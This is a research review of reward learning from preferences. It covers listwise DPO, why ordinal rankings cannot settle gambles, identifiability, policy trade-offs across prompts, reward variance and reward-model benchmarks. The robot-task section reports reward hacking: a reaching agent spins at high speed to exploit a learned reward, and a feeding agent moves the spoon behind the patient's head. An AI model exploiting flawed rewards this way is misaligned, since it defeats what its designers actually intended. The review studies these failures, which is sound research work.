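More answers per prompt brought smaller gains. With the smoothed count, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 48.7% for one pair to 50.5% when the data marked the best of three answers and 51.2% for the best of five. Ranking the top two of five gave 53.0%, but ranking all five gave 51.1%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so none of these differences is clear on its own. Liu and colleagues also found that longer lists helped both pairwise and listwise DPO, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on a listwise loss.

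Other studies change several things at once. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) raised average benchmark accuracy over DPO by 2.5 to 4.8 points on three models, but its method also combines several kinds of preference, such as different criteria for a good answer.

Longer lists could also help because their best answers tend to be better. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred answers and less on that of the rejected ones. If quality is normally distributed, the best of two answers is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five 1.16 and the best of eight 1.42. A developer who samples eight answers and trains on a single pair that includes the best one would get this benefit without using a ranking.

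## Why the right order may still give the wrong policy

Suppose the learned reward puts every trajectory the agent can produce in the right order. If actions have deterministic outcomes and the agent always starts in the same state, this order is enough to identify the best policy, which is the one that produces the top-ranked trajectory. When outcomes depend on chance, each policy produces a mixture of trajectories, and ranking these mixtures requires the sizes of the gaps between returns as well as their order.

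### A gamble that the order cannot settle

Three trajectories have returns of 0, 1.5 and 2. One policy always produces the middle trajectory, and a second produces the best or the worst with equal probability. The second policy has an expected return of 1, so the first is better. If the best trajectory's return were 10 instead of 2, the order would be the same, but the second policy would have an expected return of 5 and would be the better choice.

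The gamble wins whenever its chance of the best trajectory is higher than

(middle − worst) / (best − worst),

which is 0.75 in the first case and 0.15 in the second. The order guarantees only that this fraction lies between 0 and 1.

The robot with the cup can go wrong in the same way. Its trajectories A, B and C have returns of 3, 1 and 0. If it spills half the time when it walks straight across, walking straight has an average return of 1.5, which is better than the detour's 1. Learned returns of 3, 2 and 0 preserve the order of the trajectories, but they give the detour 2 and walking straight an average of 1.5. The agent would therefore take the detour and earn 0.5 less true return per trip on average.

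Some choices under uncertainty depend only on the order. A walk with a 10% chance of a spill is better than an equally long walk with a 20% chance under every reward that orders trajectories correctly. More generally, one policy is at least as good as another under every such reward if, for every trajectory, the first policy has at least as high a chance of producing a trajectory that ranks as high or higher.

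### What unlimited comparisons identify

Skalse and colleagues ask which changes to a reward would leave each kind of data the same, even with unlimited data. One such change, potential shaping, gives every state s a number Φ(s), with Φ = 0 at the end of an episode, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory, these additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. If Φ is the same at every starting state, all returns shift by the same amount, so the gaps between them don't change.

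| Data about complete trajectories | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry comparisons | Potential shaping of this kind |
| Error-free preferences between lotteries | This shaping and the overall scale |
| Error-free comparisons | This shaping, the overall scale and possibly more |

All three also leave undetermined the reward for any step the agent can never reach. The changes in the first two rows don't affect which policy is best in the environment where the data come from. Error-free comparisons can leave the best policy undetermined, because order alone isn't enough to identify it when outcomes depend on chance.

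How much more they leave open depends on the environment. Let p be the robot's penalty for each step and q its penalty for a spill. The order A, B, C implies only that p is positive and q is more than 2p, but walking straight across is the better policy if q is less than 4p. Suppose raters also compare the spill C with a clean trip of six steps, which is better exactly when q is more than 4p. The clean trip's true return is −1, lower than C's, so raters prefer C. This means q is less than 4p, so the order over these four trajectories implies the right policy. This works because the trajectories share the same two unknowns. If each trajectory has its own score, as answers from a language model may, no such comparison is available.

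Asking raters about lotteries is more direct. A rater could choose between a guaranteed detour and a coin toss between A and C, and that choice would show which policy is better.

The learned reward could be anything at steps the agent never reached, which matters if the agent moves to a new environment where it can reach them. Labels that follow regret cause another problem because they depend only on an action's expected result. A reward learned from them penalizes buying a lottery ticket that costs more than it pays on average, and would still do so if new odds made the ticket worth buying. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this failure for any data that depend only on expected values.

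### What disagreement reveals about size

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the more often labels disagree about which of two trajectories is better, the smaller the gap between their returns. The next table compares the robot's true returns with the learned returns that led to the wrong policy.

| Returns of A, B and C | Raters who prefer A to B | Raters who prefer B to C | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
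| 3, 1, 0 | 88% | 73% | Straight across |
| 3, 2, 0 | 73% | 88% | Detour |

With enough labels, the logistic loss can distinguish these two cases, but a loss that depends only on the order cannot. In the limit of infinite sharpness, Soft-TAC gives both sets of returns the same value, whatever the raters' preference rates. Such a loss is complete and minimal because it depends only on the order, but for the same reason it discards the information needed to choose between gambles.

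Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage of noisy labels depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If raters instead make a mistake 10% of the time on every pair, and compare all pairs equally often, the logistic loss places B halfway between A and C. The straight walk and the detour then tie, whatever B's true return.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives a plainer example. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and nearly everyone would choose accurate medical advice over dangerous advice. People make these two choices at almost identical rates, but the second improvement matters far more.

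Even a correct Bradley-Terry model may not be enough to give the right policy if it uses a different formula for the scores. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider the linear formula that LiRE uses, G(A)/(G(A) + G(B)). This formula depends only on the ratio of G(A) to G(B), so multiplying the value of every answer to one prompt by ten does not change the labels for that prompt. The labels therefore cannot show how much an improvement on one prompt is worth compared with an improvement on another.

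### One policy for many prompts

The gaps matter for language models even when the value of each answer is certain, because a model has to make trade-offs between prompts. A model with unlimited capacity could give the best answer to every prompt, so the order within each prompt would be enough. A real model has to use similar strategies for prompts it cannot tell apart, so each strategy is a gamble over which prompt it will get.

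Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with three prompts and three strategies. The numbers below follow their pattern. The model must use the same strategy for every prompt.

| Strategy | Value on prompt 1 | Value on prompt 2 | Value on prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Specialized | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The careful strategy doesn't come first on any prompt, but it has the highest total. The Borda order puts the direct strategy first because it wins more comparisons. If the careful strategy were worth only 0.1 on each prompt, every comparison would have the same result, but the direct strategy would then be best.

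Zhao and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem using comparisons alone, even with unlimited error-free labels. For any method, some values make the best achievable model better than the learned one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This worst-case result holds when prompts far outnumber strategies, and typical losses may be much smaller.

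They suspect that this affects reasoning. Backtracking, in which a model stops to check and correct its work, helps on hard problems but looks like a waste of time on easy ones. For 50 questions, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct answer that didn't, and a language model rater usually chose the direct one. However, the test included only correct answers, so it left out cases where backtracking helps by preventing a mistake.

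One remedy is to ask raters how much better one answer is than another. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that limits the loss to a constant factor. The number of numerical judgements it needs is proportional to the squared logarithm of the number of strategies. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgements from five raters of how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. The raters reported that this took about 6% to 10% longer than choosing the better answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with a squared error 56% lower than a model trained on choices alone, though some of this gain may come just from learning the scale of the amounts. Training on the amounts also improved results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

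Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong because the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. This argument is weak because the model's logistic curve describes the noise in a rater's choice between two answers and doesn't restrict how the true gaps vary between pairs.

### Rewards that fail outside the training data

The failures described so far occur even if the order is right for every trajectory. In practice, developers can check the order only on a sample of trajectories, and training may lead the agent to trajectories unlike any in the sample.

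In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. For each task, they trained a neural network on 52,326 comparisons labelled using the true reward. They tested it on 1,770 pairs from separate trajectories, then trained policies on the learned reward and on the true one.

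| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

On the reaching task, the learned reward gave the policy trained on it an average return of 45.0 and the much better policy only 3.4, so poor reinforcement learning doesn't explain why this policy was worse. The agent maximized the learned reward by folding its arm and spinning very fast. High speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the agent pushed its speed far beyond the range in those data.

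In the feeding task, most training trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore used the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of their distance. The two measures agree in front of the mouth, but behind it the signed difference keeps improving as the spoon moves further away, so the agent had an incentive to move the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the head.

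In further experiments by Tien and colleagues, removing inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. Noisy labels made policies much worse, but with two of the four kinds of noise, test accuracy was at least as high as with error-free labels. Hiding the food from the reward model in the feeding task lowered success from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the missing information harmed reward learning, not robot control. Penalizing the agent for leaving the training data made performance worse because the agent found ways to exploit the penalty too.

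Very low test error can rule out such failures only if the test covers everything the agent can do. If a test draws every possible pair with probability at least q, an error rate below q means no pair is misordered. Two actions and ten steps give 1,024 trajectories and 523,776 pairs, so even if all pairs are equally likely, the error rate would have to be below about 0.0002%. If the test never draws some trajectories, as with the spinning arm, even an error rate of zero doesn't rule out these failures.

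Collecting new data or reweighting the existing data can help as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a small example with one state and a two-dimensional action. The reward model was accurate for the initial policy, but its ranking accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then declined. Retraining the reward model with more weight on samples the current policy was likely to produce restored its accuracy near that policy. Three rounds of this retraining led to a nearly optimal policy, while ordinary training stalled. Reweighting can work only if the data contain some relevant samples, and the feeding data had few from behind the patient's head.

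### When a better ranking trains a worse agent

Rewards can also differ in how easy they are to learn from. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, learned rewards from videos of simulated agents with three body shapes. The agents had to push three blocks into a goal zone, and some did it badly. Mattson and colleagues then used each reward to train an agent with a fourth shape. They also measured how closely each learned reward's ranking of 400 separate demonstrations by agents with that fourth shape agreed with the true reward's ranking.

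| Method | Kendall's tau | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences between videos | 0.80 | Good |
| Video alignment within groups of similar quality | 0.52 | Almost as good |
| Video alignment across all qualities | 0.61 | Almost no blocks moved |
| Classifier that recognizes the goal | 0.61 | Poor |

The second method had a lower tau than the last two but trained a much better agent. The first method did best on both measures, so high agreement wasn't harmful. A similar mismatch appeared with R4, which trained the best agent on the cheetah task despite a lower agreement score than three other methods.

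Mattson and colleagues suggest that a single score can hide mistakes in a small but important part of the task. The reward learned by aligning videos of all qualities rose even at the end of a failed attempt. The timing of the reward matters too. A reward learned only from successful demonstrations trained a better agent than the true reward did, because it rewarded gradual progress while the true reward changed only when a block entered or left the zone. Potential shaping can change the timing in a similar way without affecting the order of trajectories.

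#### Gaps that are too small to learn from

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses how gaps between rewards affect policy gradient training, which raises the probability of answers that score above the model's current average. The paper defines reward variance as the variance of the reward over answers the current model gives to a prompt. Two equally likely answers with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 have a variance of 0.16. With rewards of 0.51 and 0.49, the order is the same but the variance is only 0.0001, and the model receives little signal about which answer to make more likely.

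Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the average variance. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. Even a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slow to learn from. Learning can be fast with a reward that misorders almost every pair, if it puts one good answer far above the rest. The best reward also depends on the initial model, because only reward gaps between answers the model is likely to give affect the variance. The results that compare rewards assume exact gradients and a separate adjustable parameter for every answer.

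One experiment compared reward models on a common scale. One model ranked answers in the same order as the simulated true reward but with smaller gaps between them, so its reward variance was 0.11. Five others had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 but ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers correctly. Training with the perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The average of the two had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

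These correlations include a reward built to be accurate but slow to train with, so they don't show that accuracy is usually harmful. The inaccurate rewards also lost their advantage in longer training, where the true reward they produced levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Razin and colleagues' result is therefore about progress in a limited amount of training, whereas the gamble example gives the wrong policy however long training lasts.

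#### Mistakes that help

Some errors in the order can even speed up training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) considers an excellent answer with a reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0.8 and bad ones with −1. In the simplest case, the model's score for an answer grows at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose the excellent answer has a probability of 1% and the mediocre one 30%. The average reward is then −0.44, so the rates are 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the excellent answer and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372 for the mediocre one. The model moves towards the mediocre answer and can stay there for a long time.

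If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, the average falls to −0.98. The probability of the excellent answer then grows at a rate of 0.020, and that of the mediocre one shrinks. The reward no longer ranks the mediocre answer above the bad one, but training reaches the best answer sooner. Some other errors, such as those on answers that the model almost never gives, make little difference.

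Shang and colleagues tested the idea on prompts with two formatting constraints. Partial credit, with half a point for each constraint met, ranks partly correct answers above completely wrong ones, while an all-or-nothing reward, with a point only for meeting both, scores them the same. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit sometimes led the model to learn only that constraint, while the all-or-nothing reward taught both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some other cases, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

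### Whether ranking accuracy predicts the result

Accuracy is a much better guide when a developer doesn't train on the reward. In best-of-N sampling, a language model produces N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Only the top of the order matters, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers per prompt. In most categories of its benchmark, a reward model has to pick the correct answer out of four. Accuracy on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with average performance on other tasks.

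They also trained language models on 17 of the rewards with PPO, a common policy gradient method. Accuracy helped identify the worst reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced similarly good language models. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the language model being trained, even if its benchmark score was high. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training. They advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

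Other comparisons mostly support a weak positive relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, but results varied considerably at similar accuracy. The relationship was stronger for best-of-N sampling than for PPO. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), reward models with higher benchmark scores generally produced better models, but not always. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model improved results mainly by encouraging longer answers. A 72-billion-parameter version kept lengths more stable and led to the highest scores.

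Shang and colleagues found an even weaker relationship. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model to simulate the true reward. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They then stopped counting a misordered pair as an error if the worse answer scored below the language model's average, since training wouldn't favour that answer anyway. This usually improved the correlation, but it stayed below 0.4.

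A benchmark that matches the task may predict policy performance better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can rank answers according to individual users' preferences. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier benchmarks. For best-of-N sampling, the correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.09 for both earlier benchmarks. Even 0.37 is too low for a developer to choose a reward model by ranking accuracy alone.
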